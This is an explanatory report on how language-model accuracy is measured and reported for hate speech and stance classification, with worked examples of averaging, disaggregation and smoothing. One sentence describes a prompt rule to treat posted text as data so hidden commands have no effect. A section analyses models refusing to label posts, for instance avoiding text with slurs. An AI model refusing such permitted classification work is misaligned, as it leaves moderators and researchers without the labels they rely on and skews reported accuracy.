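# Task-Level Reporting of Language Model Accuracy on Sensitive Text Classification

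## Sensitive classification tasks and how their accuracy is measured

A sensitive classification task involves sorting text into categories on a socially contested matter, where errors can harm people or distort debate. Examples include deciding whether a post is hate speech or which side of the abortion debate it takes. Until a few years ago, researchers and companies mostly trained a separate program for each task on thousands of labelled examples. Now they often use large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which can label text from written instructions alone.

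Companies and researchers tend to report a model's performance on sensitive text classification as a single number, such as 93% accuracy or 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. That number can combine results from several tasks, dozens of topics and many languages. To interpret it, readers need to know what the model had to decide, who determined the right answers, and which errors the score counts.

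### Two running examples

Hate speech most commonly means abusive content that targets people because of their race, gender or another protected characteristic, according to *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Röttger, 2023). The people attacked are called the target group. For example, the invented post "The immigrants on our street are too lazy to sort their own rubbish" is "hateful" under this definition because it insults people as members of a group. The same complaint about one untidy neighbour would not be hate speech, however rude. Some datasets add a third label, "offensive", for language that is crude or insulting but falls short of hate, and some readers would give this post that label.

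Stance detection is the task of deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target. For example, if the target is the legalisation of abortion, the correct label for the invented post "I'm furious that my sister had to go abroad to end her pregnancy" is "for". If the target were climate policy, the correct label would be "neutral". A sentiment classifier would label the post negative because its tone is angry. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the emotional tone of a text from the side its author takes. The post doesn't name abortion or the law, so the model has to infer the connection.

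### How a language model assigns a label

The person running the model writes a prompt with an instruction, a definition, the text to classify and a list of permitted answers. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) includes the prompts from its tests of hate speech detection. They begin with an instruction to classify the text for hate speech, followed by a definition with a line on what "hate" and "non-hate" each mean. The model must then judge the whole text, treat it as data (so that a command hidden inside a post has no effect) and choose exactly one answer. Ordinary software reads the chosen word and stores it as the label.

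In commercial use, the definition is often the organisation's own policy. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes pasting that policy into the prompt of an unmodified model as standard practice. This is cheap, and the model does not need retraining when the policy changes.

The wording of the policy can determine the correct label. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two moderation prompts for hate speech, both allowing only the answers REMOVE and ALLOW. Under the permissive policy, a platform removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people. Under the strict one, it removes anything derogatory or disrespectful, and any post it is unsure about. The rubbish post would probably be allowed under the permissive policy and removed under the strict one, and both decisions would be correct.

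Some systems produce a probability instead of a word. ShieldGemma, a moderation model, takes a post and a policy and computes the probability that "Yes", rather than "No", is the answer to whether the post breaks the policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) counts a post as a violation if that probability is at least 0.5. A deployer (an organisation that uses someone else's model) could raise the threshold to 0.8. The system would then flag fewer harmless posts but miss more hateful ones, so its accuracy depends on the threshold even when the model and policy stay the same.

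### Who relies on the labels, and what errors cost them

Social media platforms use such labels on a very large scale. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would do more of the enforcement work on Facebook and Instagram, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. According to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and Meta planned to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026.

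When a platform's model misses a hateful post, the post stays visible to the people it attacks. Röttger cites misogynistic and homophobic content that remained on Facebook for weeks. When the model wrongly flags a harmless post, the platform silences someone who broke no rule and who may well be arguing against hate. Röttger's examples of wrongful removals include anti-racist Facebook posts and innocuous tweets about football.

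Social scientists use the same kind of labels to count opinions in studies of elections or public health campaigns. Model errors can skew these counts. Suppose a sample holds 500 posts supporting legal abortion and 500 opposing it, and the model labels a fifth of the supportive posts as neutral. The researcher then counts 400 supportive posts and 500 opposing ones, and reports a lead for opponents that does not exist. Equal errors on both sides would not change the balance, so the direction of the errors matters more to the researcher than their number.

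Some firms buy moderation as a service, such as a newspaper with a comment section or a games company with a chat channel. Missed posts expose the firm's customers to abuse under its own name, and wrongly flagged posts leave its staff to deal with aggrieved customers. Because the firm did not build the model, it may know the model's accuracy only from the seller.

### One thousand posts, counted

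The usual measures come from a table called the confusion matrix, which compares the model's labels with the human labels. Suppose a platform samples 1,000 posts. Human labellers judge 100 hateful and 900 harmless, and the model flags 125 as hateful.

| | Model flags it | Model lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Humans say harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
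| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts labelled correctly | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 93.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 80 / 125 | 64% |
| Recall | Share of hateful posts that the model flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False-negative rate | Share of hateful posts missed | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless posts wrongly flagged | 45 / 900 | 5% |
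| F1, hateful class | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.711 |
| F1, harmless class | The same, with "harmless" as the class to find | 2 × 0.977 × 0.95 / (0.977 + 0.95) | 0.963 |
| Macro-F1 | Plain average of the F1 scores | (0.711 + 0.963) / 2 | 0.837 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracies on each class | (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 | 0.875 |

For the harmless class, precision is 855 out of the 875 posts let through, and recall is 855 out of 900. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is close to the smaller of the two, so a model cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Flagging every post would give the harmful class a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, but an F1 of only 0.18.

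Accuracy is the highest score here because most posts in the sample are harmless. A model that never flagged anything would still be 90% accurate, with a recall of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Real test sets have the same weakness. In one set of 3,203 social media comments that Paschalides and colleagues used, calling every comment harmless would be right 76% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.431. They report macro-F1 because it gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight, however rare one of them is.

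A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 such samples. The interval is about 71% to 87% for the recall in the table, which is based on 100 hateful posts, and about 92% to 95% for the accuracy, which is based on all 1,000 posts.

Precision also depends on how common hate speech is. If the same model, with the same error rates, classifies 10,000 posts of which 100 are hateful, it still catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 harmless posts. Its precision drops from 64% to 14%. Hate speech made up 0.02% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2022, according to Meta figures cited by Röttger, whereas hateful items make up 24% to 69% of the test sets of Paschalides and colleagues. Precision on such test sets is therefore a poor predictor of precision on a live platform.

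Current commercial models show a clear trade-off between the two kinds of error. On HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, Paschalides and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-6 Sol caught 78%, with a precision of 64%. These results and the size of the test set imply that Luna wrongly flagged roughly 44% of the non-hateful posts and Sol about 20%. Sol has the higher macro-F1 (0.776 against 0.677) and is the better choice for a platform that deletes flagged posts automatically, but a platform that sends every flag to a human reviewer might still prefer Luna.

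Platforms choose which of these measures to publish. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced worldwide figures for "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Social Media Today quotes them as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also reported removing less than 1% of all content. Together, these figures put wrongful removals at less than about 0.13% of all content, which sounds far better than "up to 13% of removals" but describes the same mistakes. Neither percentage covers the violating posts that Meta left up. A platform can raise its precision by removing only the most blatant cases, and Social Media Today notes that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell by 20%.

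### Where the right answers come from

Researchers compute every count in the confusion matrix by treating the human answer, called the gold label, as correct. Usually several people label each text, and the majority answer becomes the gold label. Paschalides and colleagues gave each HateXplain post its majority label and dropped posts that had none. Comments in their 3,203-item set had three judges each on average, who could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and were kept only if "yes" or "no" had a strict majority. Researchers can also choose the label in advance. For HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test sentences, the researchers decided what each sentence should express and then had people check it.

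Dropping posts with split votes makes scoring cleaner but removes many of the posts that people found hardest, so the score reflects performance on the clearer ones. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that tasks of this kind often have no single true answer that people agree on.

### Breaking a score down

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting performance separately for each task, topic, group or language. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which applies the term to groups of people, shows why it is needed with a simple example. If a test set has 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong is 90% accurate overall.

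The broadest way to break down accuracy is by task, and even small changes to a task can affect the score. On HateXplain, GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 of 0.776 when separating hateful posts from all others, but 0.604 when separating hateful, offensive and normal posts in the same collection. Stance detection is best broken down by topic, since a model that correctly classifies arguments about climate change may misclassify arguments about abortion. SemEval-2016, a research competition, supplied a widely used set of tweets for checking this. Within hate speech detection, one can score each type of statement separately, such as threats, slurs, or posts that quote hateful language to condemn it. HateCheck has 29 such types. Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck as a whole and 0.682 on the 3,203 real comments. The two sets have different texts, definitions and labellers, so we can't attribute the gap to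 one cause, but it is far too large for either score to represent "hate speech detection in English".

The target-group level bears most directly on fairness. Badhe and Tiwari explain that models often rely on associations between keywords and abuse, and so flag harmless posts that merely mention a minority. They measure this with a false-positive rate restricted to posts associated with particular groups. In the 1,000-post example, suppose 60 of the 900 harmless posts mention Muslims and the model flags 18 of them. The false-positive rate is then 30% for those posts and 3% for the other 840, a difference that the overall rate of 5% does not show. The group-specific rate and the overall score can also change by different amounts. Badhe and Tiwari added a short list of rules and exceptions, learned from a few hundred labelled examples, to the policy prompt. Across three datasets, macro-F1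 rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points, while false-positive rates for such groups fell by as much as 24.1 points.

The last two levels are language and time. Röttger criticises hate speech research for treating English as representative of all languages and current hate speech as representative of future hate speech, and found that models trained on posts from one period generally did better on older posts than on newer ones. Accuracy can also be broken down by more than one level at once, such as target group and language. A model can do well on German text and on hate speech against women, but still do poorly on hate speech against women in German.

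Meta's most recent accuracy claim is an average with no breakdown, which can hide worse results in some languages. In November 2026 the company said that its newer AI systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10% more violations. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes that statement alongside Meta employees who told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on English posts and 10 on posts in other languages. If the AI makes 72 on the English posts and 15 on the rest, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on posts in other languages.

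## How averages hide weak tasks, and how many labels a breakdown needs

Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes is an average, and so is almost any single score for a model that does several jobs. If a model's accuracy is a₁ on the first of k tasks, a₂ on the second and so on, its aggregate score is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1. With equal weights, each of twenty tasks counts for 5%. A model that scores 90% on nineteen of them and 50% on the last averages (19 × 90 + 50) / 20 = 88%. If the last task is a yes-or-no question with as many yeses as noes, a coin would also score 50%, yet this complete failure costs the model only two points.

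A model can average 88% over twenty tasks and still score zero on one of them if it averages 92.6% on the other nineteen. If a model's average accuracy over k equally weighted tasks is A, it must score at least 1 − k(1 − A) on its weakest task. For example, a model that averages 98% over twenty tasks must score at least 60% on each. The guaranteed minimum is above zero only when A exceeds (k − 1)/k, which is 95% for twenty tasks.

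Evaluators usually weight either by task, as above, or by item, so that every post counts equally. Suppose the nineteen good tasks have 1,000 posts each. The item-weighted score is then 89.8% if the weak task has 100 posts and 76.2% if it has 10,000. Item weights suit a platform that wants to know what share of all its posts the model labels correctly, provided the test set has the same mix of posts as the platform. But errors on posts about a small group then barely affect the score, because the group is small. Any accuracy figure for a pooled test set is item-weighted, including a figure for "hate speech detection" that pools a dozen target groups.

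### A worked case: TweetEval

*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) combined seven existing tweet classification tasks into one English benchmark, whose global score is the plain average of the seven task scores. The best model in the paper was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which the researchers trained further on 60 million tweets and then on each task. Its scores are now outdated, but the arithmetic still applies. The validation scores below come from tweets that the researchers set aside for tuning, and the test scores come from the final test sets.

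| Task | Test tweets | Measure | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji prediction (20 emoji) | 50,000 | Macro-F1 | 26.2 | 31.6 |
| Emotion | 1,421 | Macro-F1 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Hate speech | 2,970 | Macro-F1 | 79.6 | 55.5 |
| Irony | 784 | F1, ironic class | 75.6 | 62.5 |
| Offensive language | 860 | Macro-F1 | 77.7 | 81.6 |
| Sentiment | 11,906 | Average recall over classes | 74.2 | 72.9 |
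| Stance | 1,249 | Average F1 of "for" and "against" | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Global score | | Average of the above | 69.4 | 65.2 |

Between validation and test, the hate speech score fell by 24 points and the global score by four. Irony also fell sharply, but the scores for emoji, emotion and offensive language rose and offset part of the loss. The global score also depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. Weighting by tweet would give emoji prediction 72% of the total weight and lower the global score from 65.2 to about 42. The seven task scores aren't on a common scale either, since 31.6 on choosing among twenty emoji may well be a better performance than 55.5 on choosing between two labels.

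A passable average can hide a very poor result on one task. The simplest classifier in the comparison, a support vector machine using short sequences of words and letters, scored 53.5 overall but 36.7 on hate speech. Basile, Bosco and colleagues, who built the hate speech dataset for the HatEval competition, report in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019) that giving every tweet the most common label also earns a macro-F1 of 0.367.

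The stance score, which makes up a seventh of the global score, is itself an average over five topics: abortion (280 test tweets), atheism (220), climate change (169), feminism (285) and Hillary Clinton (295). Abortion accounts for about a fifth of the stance data, so its weight in the global score is about 3%. A 30-point drop on abortion would lower the global score by roughly one point.

The best model in *TweetEval* did badly on one of the five topics, climate change. The paper's code repository includes the model's predictions for each topic. The model labelled all 169 climate change tweets "for" or neutral, so it missed every opposing tweet in the test set, and its F1 for "against" is zero. Its score on climate change alone could not exceed 50 on the benchmark's own measure, even if it had recognised every supportive tweet, but the published stance score is 72.6.

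Barbieri and colleagues attribute the low hate speech score to a change in topics between the training and test tweets, which the organisers collected at different times. In *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women*, Ishmam (2020) compared the labels and found that annotators had marked 98% of the training tweets with the hashtags #BuildTheWall or #BuildThatWall as hateful, but only 35% of the test tweets with the same hashtags. For tweets containing a common insult against women, the share fell from 78% to 43%. A model that learned to treat the hashtags as a sign of hate would flag many harmless test tweets, and the competition entries did so. According to Basile and colleagues, the three best English systems made 569 identical errors, and 89% of those were false positives.

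Entries in the same competition averaged a macro-F1 of 0.448 in English and 0.682 in Spanish. *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models* (2020) notes that the organisers' report did not explain the gap, and its researchers re-partitioned the English data before using it. The 55.5 therefore reflects both a real weakness (reliance on keywords) and a quirk of the dataset. Reporting the task score lets readers look for the reason, as these researchers did, whereas the 65.2 average hides the low score.

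Some rankings replace the average with a win rate, the share of task-by-task comparisons with other models that a model wins. On the *TweetEval* leaderboard, BERTweet has the best average, at 67.9, and TimeLMs-2021 comes second with 66.2. *TimeLMs* (2022) reports that the two models have the same architecture and that BERTweet was trained on substantially more data. But TimeLMs-2021 scores higher on five of the seven tasks, so a win rate would put it first. BERTweet leads on the average because of irony, where it scores 82.1 against 64.5. In a win rate, that 17.6-point gap counts the same as the 0.3-point gap on sentiment. A win rate also doesn't show whether the winning score is good. BERTweet wins hate speech detection with a poor score of 56.4.

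*SuperTweetEval* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2023), a successor to TweetEval, has twelve tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. A score can be an accuracy, an F1, a correlation, or the share of tweets for which the right emoji is among the model's first five guesses. The hate speech score averages an F1 for separating hateful tweets from the rest and a macro-F1 for naming the type of hate, such as hate based on age or disability. A model that scores 90 on separating hateful tweets and 50 on naming the type gets 70 overall. A model that scores 70 on both gets the same result, though it is far worse at finding hate. Antypas and colleagues chose this average partly so that poor results on rare types would not lower the score too much. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a deployer worried about one of those rare types learns little from the combined score.

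Averages still hide weak tasks, even for much stronger models. As described in the previous section, GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 was 0.976 on HateCheck and 0.682 on real comments. The average of the two, 0.829, is not close to either score.

### Rare classes and the precision of a flag

Accuracy on a single task is also an average of the model's accuracy on hateful posts (its recall) and its accuracy on harmless ones, weighted by each group's share of the test set. When hateful posts are rare, recall has little effect on the task's accuracy.

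High overall accuracy can hide a failure to detect a rare class, as a widely used hate speech dataset shows. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) describes a set of about 25,000 tweets, labelled by crowd workers, from Twitter users who had written terms that internet users had identified as hateful. Although the tweets were selected this way, a majority of labellers saw hate speech in only 5% of them. *HateCheck* (2020) used 24,783 tweets from the collection and merged "offensive" and "neither" into a single non-hateful class, which left 1,430 hateful tweets (5.8%). A program that always answers "not hateful" is 94.2% accurate on this set and has zero recall for hateful tweets.

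Test sets often contain a far larger share of hateful posts than random samples do, because their makers want enough hateful examples to train and score models. *NaijaHate* (2024) labelled a random sample of Nigerian tweets and found about 0.16% of them hateful. In HatEval, about 10% of the labelled tweets were hateful, and Basile and colleagues raised the share to 42% in the English test set.

Precision falls as hate speech gets rarer, as in the 1,000-post example. If p is the share of posts that are hateful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, precision is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). The table applies this formula to a model with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

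| Share of posts that are hateful | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A balanced test set | 95% |
| 42% | HatEval's English test set | 93% |
| 10% | HatEval's tweets before rebalancing | 67% |
| 5.8% | The 24,783 tweets in *HateCheck* | 53% |
| 1% | An invented platform | 15% |
| 0.16% | Random Nigerian tweets | 3% |

In the last row, the model wrongly flags about 35 posts for every hateful one it catches. This probably overstates false positives, because most random posts are about everyday topics and are easier to classify correctly than the keyword-laden posts in test sets. The estimate may also overstate recall. *NaijaHate* reports that hateful and offensive tweets were more varied in its random sample than in its training samples, which should make them harder to recognise.

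Prevalence also distorts comparisons between cells. Suppose 10% of the posts that mention one group are hateful, and 1% of the posts that mention another. A model with identical error rates on both has a precision of 67% for the first group and 15% for the second, and its F1 for the hateful class drops from 0.77 to 0.26. These figures make the model look much worse on the second group. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on prevalence in this way, so they are better for comparing groups. Precision still matters to moderators because it is the share of flagged posts that are actually hateful. A good breakdown therefore gives all three measures, along with the share of hateful posts in each cell.

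### What happens to refusals

Language models sometimes refuse to label a post or return an answer that isn't permitted. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 posts and labels 828 of the other 900 correctly. Its accuracy is 92% if the evaluator excludes the refusals and 82.8% if the evaluator counts them as errors.

Leaving refusals out of the score is most misleading when they cluster on one kind of post. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts are hateful, and the model refuses 60 of those and 40 of the harmless ones, perhaps because it avoids text with slurs. It correctly identifies 36 of the 40 hateful posts it answers. Recall is then 90% on answered hateful posts and 36% on all hateful posts, while overall accuracy is still 92% on answered posts and 82.8% on all posts.

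Software on a live platform must still handle a post that the model refuses to classify. If it leaves the post up, the 40 refusals on harmless posts count as correct by luck, and the whole system is 86.8% accurate. If it takes the post down, the 60 refusals on hateful posts count as correct instead, and accuracy is 88.8%. If it passes the post to a person, staff must spend time reviewing it. The same model output supports at least four accuracy figures between 82.8% and 92%, and readers can convert one into another only if the evaluator reports the number of refusals for each class and each cell.

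### How many labels a cell needs

Publishing a score for every cell would remove most of these problems, but each score needs its own labelled posts. For an accuracy a measured on n randomly chosen posts, the usual 95% interval is a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). At 70% accuracy, TweetEval's 280 abortion tweets give an interval of ±5.4 points, and its 169 climate tweets give one of ±6.9. An interval of ±2 points takes about 2,000 posts. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many labels. With 280 posts per topic, the accuracies on two topics have to differ by about 7.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

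A breakdown with twenty cells needs 5,600 labelled posts for a margin of error of ±5.4 points in each cell. For ±2 points it needs 40,000 posts, or 120,000 individual judgements if three people label each post. Measuring recall takes more labels, because only the hateful posts count towards it. To find 280 hateful posts for a single cell by labelling posts at random, a platform would need to label about 4,800 posts if 5.8% are hateful, 28,000 if 1% are, and 175,000 at the rate in the Nigerian sample.

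Having many cells also produces false alarms. Suppose a model is 70% accurate in each of twenty cells, and an evaluator tests each cell for a difference from 70% at the 5% level. The chance that at least one cell appears different is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 280 posts per cell, the lowest of the twenty measured accuracies will typically be about 65%. With 33 posts per cell, it will typically be about 55%, and a journalist or regulator who looks only at the lowest figure will report a weakness the model doesn't have.

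The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With twenty cells of 280 posts each, a cell then has to fall 8.3 points below the norm, instead of 5.4, to count as different. This keeps false alarms rare but misses more real problems. An evaluator would detect a cell with a true accuracy of 62% about four times in five without the correction, and a little less than half the time with it. Labelling new posts in the suspicious cells is often a better remedy, because a cell that scored lowest by chance will usually score closer to the norm on new data.

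### Why the labelled posts must be a random sample

All of these intervals assume that the labelled posts were chosen at random. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, argue that this assumption often fails for live systems, where human graders tend to see items because of a complaint or an automatic flag. For example, if a platform's staff label only the posts that users report, hateful posts in a closed group where nobody complains never enter the recall calculation.

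Kawano and colleagues demonstrate the effect of non-random sampling on PRISM, a collection of conversations with various language models in which users rated every reply from 1 to 100. They drew samples in which replies the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The correlation between a reply's rating and its chance of selection was only about 0.03, but the estimates were still biased. Larger samples did not help, because the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

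A random sample can give some posts a higher chance of selection than others. A platform could label one in ten of the posts that its model flags as suspicious and one in a thousand of the rest, then count each labelled post from the first group ten times and each from the second a thousand times. This finds many more hateful posts for the same money. The method works as long as every post has some chance of selection and the platform knows that chance.

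### Getting more from few labels

Statistical offices have faced the same shortage of data for decades. A national survey may interview thousands of people but only a handful in a given county. "Small area estimation" methods combine a county's few answers with information from elsewhere. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) mentions one product of these methods, a map of adult skills in US states and counties. Kawano and colleagues apply the methods to AI evaluation in three steps, with cells in place of counties.

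The first step is to compute the direct estimate, which is the average accuracy over the labelled items in the cell, weighted if some items were more likely to be selected. In an invented example, a moderation model has classified the 1,000 posts in a cell. People check 50 of the posts at random and find that the model was right on 35, so the direct estimate is 70%.

The second step uses a model's predictions to correct for chance differences between the sample and the whole cell. Suppose a second language model, acting as a judge, predicts for all 1,000 posts whether the moderation model was right. It rates the moderation model as right on 80% of all posts and on 84% of the 50 posts that people checked, so the sample seems to contain slightly easier posts than the cell as a whole. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all posts and adds the difference between the people's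 average and the judge's average on the checked posts: 80 + (70 − 84) = 66%. The judge overestimates accuracy, but the overestimate appears in both of its figures and cancels out. Kawano and colleagues use a version that multiplies the correction by a factor λ, which they estimate from the data of all cells together. With λ = 0.5, the result would be 70 + 0.5 × (80 − 84) = 68%. If the judge's predictions are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the result stays close to the direct estimate of 70%.

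This second step still treats each cell mostly on its own. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) also use labels from related tasks to learn how the automated prediction relates to the truth, and they still correct each task's estimate with its own labels.

The third step, smoothing, pulls each cell's estimate towards the value one would expect from the other cells. The expected value comes from a regression across cells, for instance of accuracy on the judge's average score in each cell. The smoothed estimate is

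γ × (the cell's own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (the expected value), with γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

Here d is the variance of the cell's own estimate, which shrinks with more labels, and σ is the typical distance between a cell's true accuracy and its expected value. A cell with many labels has a small d and a γ near 1, so its final estimate stays close to its own estimate. With few labels, the final estimate is mostly the expected value. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, had already used a similar combination to estimate a language model's accuracy by topic, and obtained smaller errors than with either component alone. Kawano and colleagues add the corrected input from the second step and an extension for nested cells, in which a cell's estimate draws most on the cells most closely related to it.

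They tested the method on two datasets in which every outcome was already known. They hid 90% of the outcomes, estimated each cell from the rest, and compared the estimates with the true values, repeating this 100 times. Neither dataset concerns hate speech or stance.

The first dataset contains the answers of Microsoft's phi-4 model to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, with about 27 labelled answers per type. The direct estimates had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 8.2 percentage points. The full method, which used the success rate of some 2,200 earlier models on each question as its prediction, reduced this to 5.9. That is almost as much as doubling the number of labels, which would have brought the direct estimates to 5.6. The results depended heavily on the quality of the prediction. When Kawano and colleagues used the answers of a single weak model instead, the plain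 correction without λ raised the error to about 10.5 points, while the full method lowered it to between 7.0 and 7.2. Smoothing towards a common average, without any prediction, reduced the error only to 8.0.

The second test is closer to a platform's position, because a platform has no record of 2,200 models labelling its posts last week. It uses the 68,371 rated replies in PRISM, divided into 63 cells by language model and type of conversation, with about 108 ratings per cell. OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model scored every reply for about six dollars in total. Its scores correlated weakly with individual ratings (0.40) but very closely with the cell averages (0.93). The best variant reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on the 100-point rating scale.

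Besides the judge's score, that variant used a record of whether the user had chosen the reply over its rivals. Users rated chosen replies 82 on average and the rest 54. Moderation data rarely include such a strong signal for every post. With the judge alone, the best variant had an error of 1.9 and improved on the direct estimates by 22% instead of 39%, which is still a good return on six dollars.

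### When smoothing hides the weak cell

Smoothing improves the estimates for most cells, but it most changes the exceptional ones, which a breakdown is meant to reveal. Suppose that true accuracies typically lie within about 5 points of their expected values (σ = 5). For one cell, the regression predicts 85% accuracy, but accuracy on the labelled posts is 50%. The table shows the formula's results for this cell, treating σ and the expected value as known.

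| Labels in the cell | Own estimate (95% interval) | γ | Smoothed estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 50% (33–67%) | 0.25 | 76% (68–85%) |
| 100 | 50% (40–60%) | 0.50 | 68% (61–74%) |
| 400 | 50% (45–55%) | 0.80 | 57% (53–61%) |

With 33 labels, the report gives a model that is wrong half the time an accuracy of 76%, with an interval that excludes the true value. Even with 400 labels, the interval narrowly excludes it. The error comes from assuming that a serious failure, such as a classifier that was never trained on a particular dialect, belongs to the same bell curve as the ordinary variation among the other cells. The formula is correct under that assumption. If accuracies did follow a bell curve with a spread of 5 points, a cell 35 points below its expected value would be practically impossible, and bad luck in the sample would be the better explanation.

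In practice σ is estimated from the data, so an extreme cell raises it. By a rough calculation, one outlier among 34 cells would raise σ from 5 to about 8, and the estimate with 33 labels would fall from 76% to about 70%. The improvement is modest, and the larger σ weakens the smoothing of the other 33 cells, which needed it. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* identifies the cause as a general limitation of the standard models, which use a single variance to determine how strongly every area moves towards the centre.

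If the judge rates the moderation model poorly on posts in that dialect, the expected value for the cell will also be low, and smoothing will do no harm. But a judge trained on much the same text as the moderation model may miss the same weaknesses. Nested cells help in a similar way when the whole branch is weak. If a model does badly on everything in German, the estimate for hate speech against women in German will be pulled toward other poor results, but if only that cell is weak, it will be pulled toward good ones.

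Because smoothing can introduce bias, Kawano and colleagues check each candidate method against held-out labels before using it. They split the labelled items into five parts, fit each method on four of them, and compare its estimates with direct estimates from the fifth. The direct estimates are also noisy, so the procedure subtracts the error that this noise adds. In the one PRISM sample that they present in detail, the procedure ranked seven candidate methods in the order of their true errors. Over 100 PRISM samples, its estimate of the chosen method's error was only 7% too high on average, while ordinary cross-validation overstated the error by a factor of four.

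This protects well against a method that is poor overall, but it protects a single cell much less, because the score used to choose between the methods is an average over cells. In the earlier example with 34 cells and 33 labels in each, 33 cells have true accuracies near 85% and one has 50%. With σ = 5, the typical error over all cells is about 6.3 points for the direct estimates and about 5.9 for the smoothed ones, even though the smoothed estimates miss the weak cell by 26 points. Smoothing would therefore be chosen even if the validation score were perfect. On PRISM, Kawano and colleagues also weight the cells by their share of traffic, which would make a small group count for even less.

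Their evidence that the intervals are reliable is also averaged over cells. In both studies, between 93% and 96% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. An average of 95% over 34 cells could mean 97% in 33 of them and 30% in the last. Their benchmark study also leaves out cells whose sampled labels all agree, because their estimated variance is zero. This happened to fewer than one cell per sample in their data. It would happen more often in moderation, where a model with 95% accuracy has about a one in four chance of getting 27 labelled posts in a row right.

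A simple additional check, comparing each cell's own estimate with its expected value, would catch the cell in the table. Its estimate is 35 points below the expected value, while the formula implies a typical gap of √(σ² + d), or about 10 points with 33 labels. A gap 3.5 times the typical size should occur in about one in 2,000 cells, so it deserves attention even in a breakdown with dozens of cells. Outsiders can run this check too if the evaluator publishes each cell's own estimate and number of labels next to the smoothed figure.

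The evaluator can then pay for more labels only in the suspicious cell. Labeling 400 items in each of the 34 cells would take 13,600 labels. Starting with 33 per cell and adding 400 new ones in the suspicious cell takes 1,522, and those 400 measure that cell's accuracy to within about five points without smoothing.

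## Benchmark results for stance on abortion and other contested topics

TweetEval's stance tweets, on abortion and four other topics, come from SemEval-2016 Task 6, a competition that 19 teams entered. Many later studies use the competition's scoring rule. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) lists each team's result on every topic next to the team's official score, so readers can easily check what the official score leaves out.

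### The SemEval-2016 tweets and their official score

The organisers collected tweets that ended with a hashtag such as #proChoice or #prayToEndAbortion, then deleted the hashtag so that it would not reveal the author's stance. At least eight people judged whether each tweet's author supported the target, opposed it or was neutral, or whether the tweet gave no clue. They marked fewer than 1% of tweets as neutral, so the organisers merged those with the "no clue" tweets. Later papers often call the merged label "neutral", but it nearly always means that the author's stance is unclear. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, report that for 28% of the tweets, fewer than 60% of the judges agreed. The organisers excluded these tweets, so the benchmark is probably easier than the original set.

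The table shows each topic's size and label balance, and two sets of results on the official measure. The "fixed answer" results come from a program that ignores the text and always gives the topic's more common side, which is "for" on climate change and "against" on the other four.

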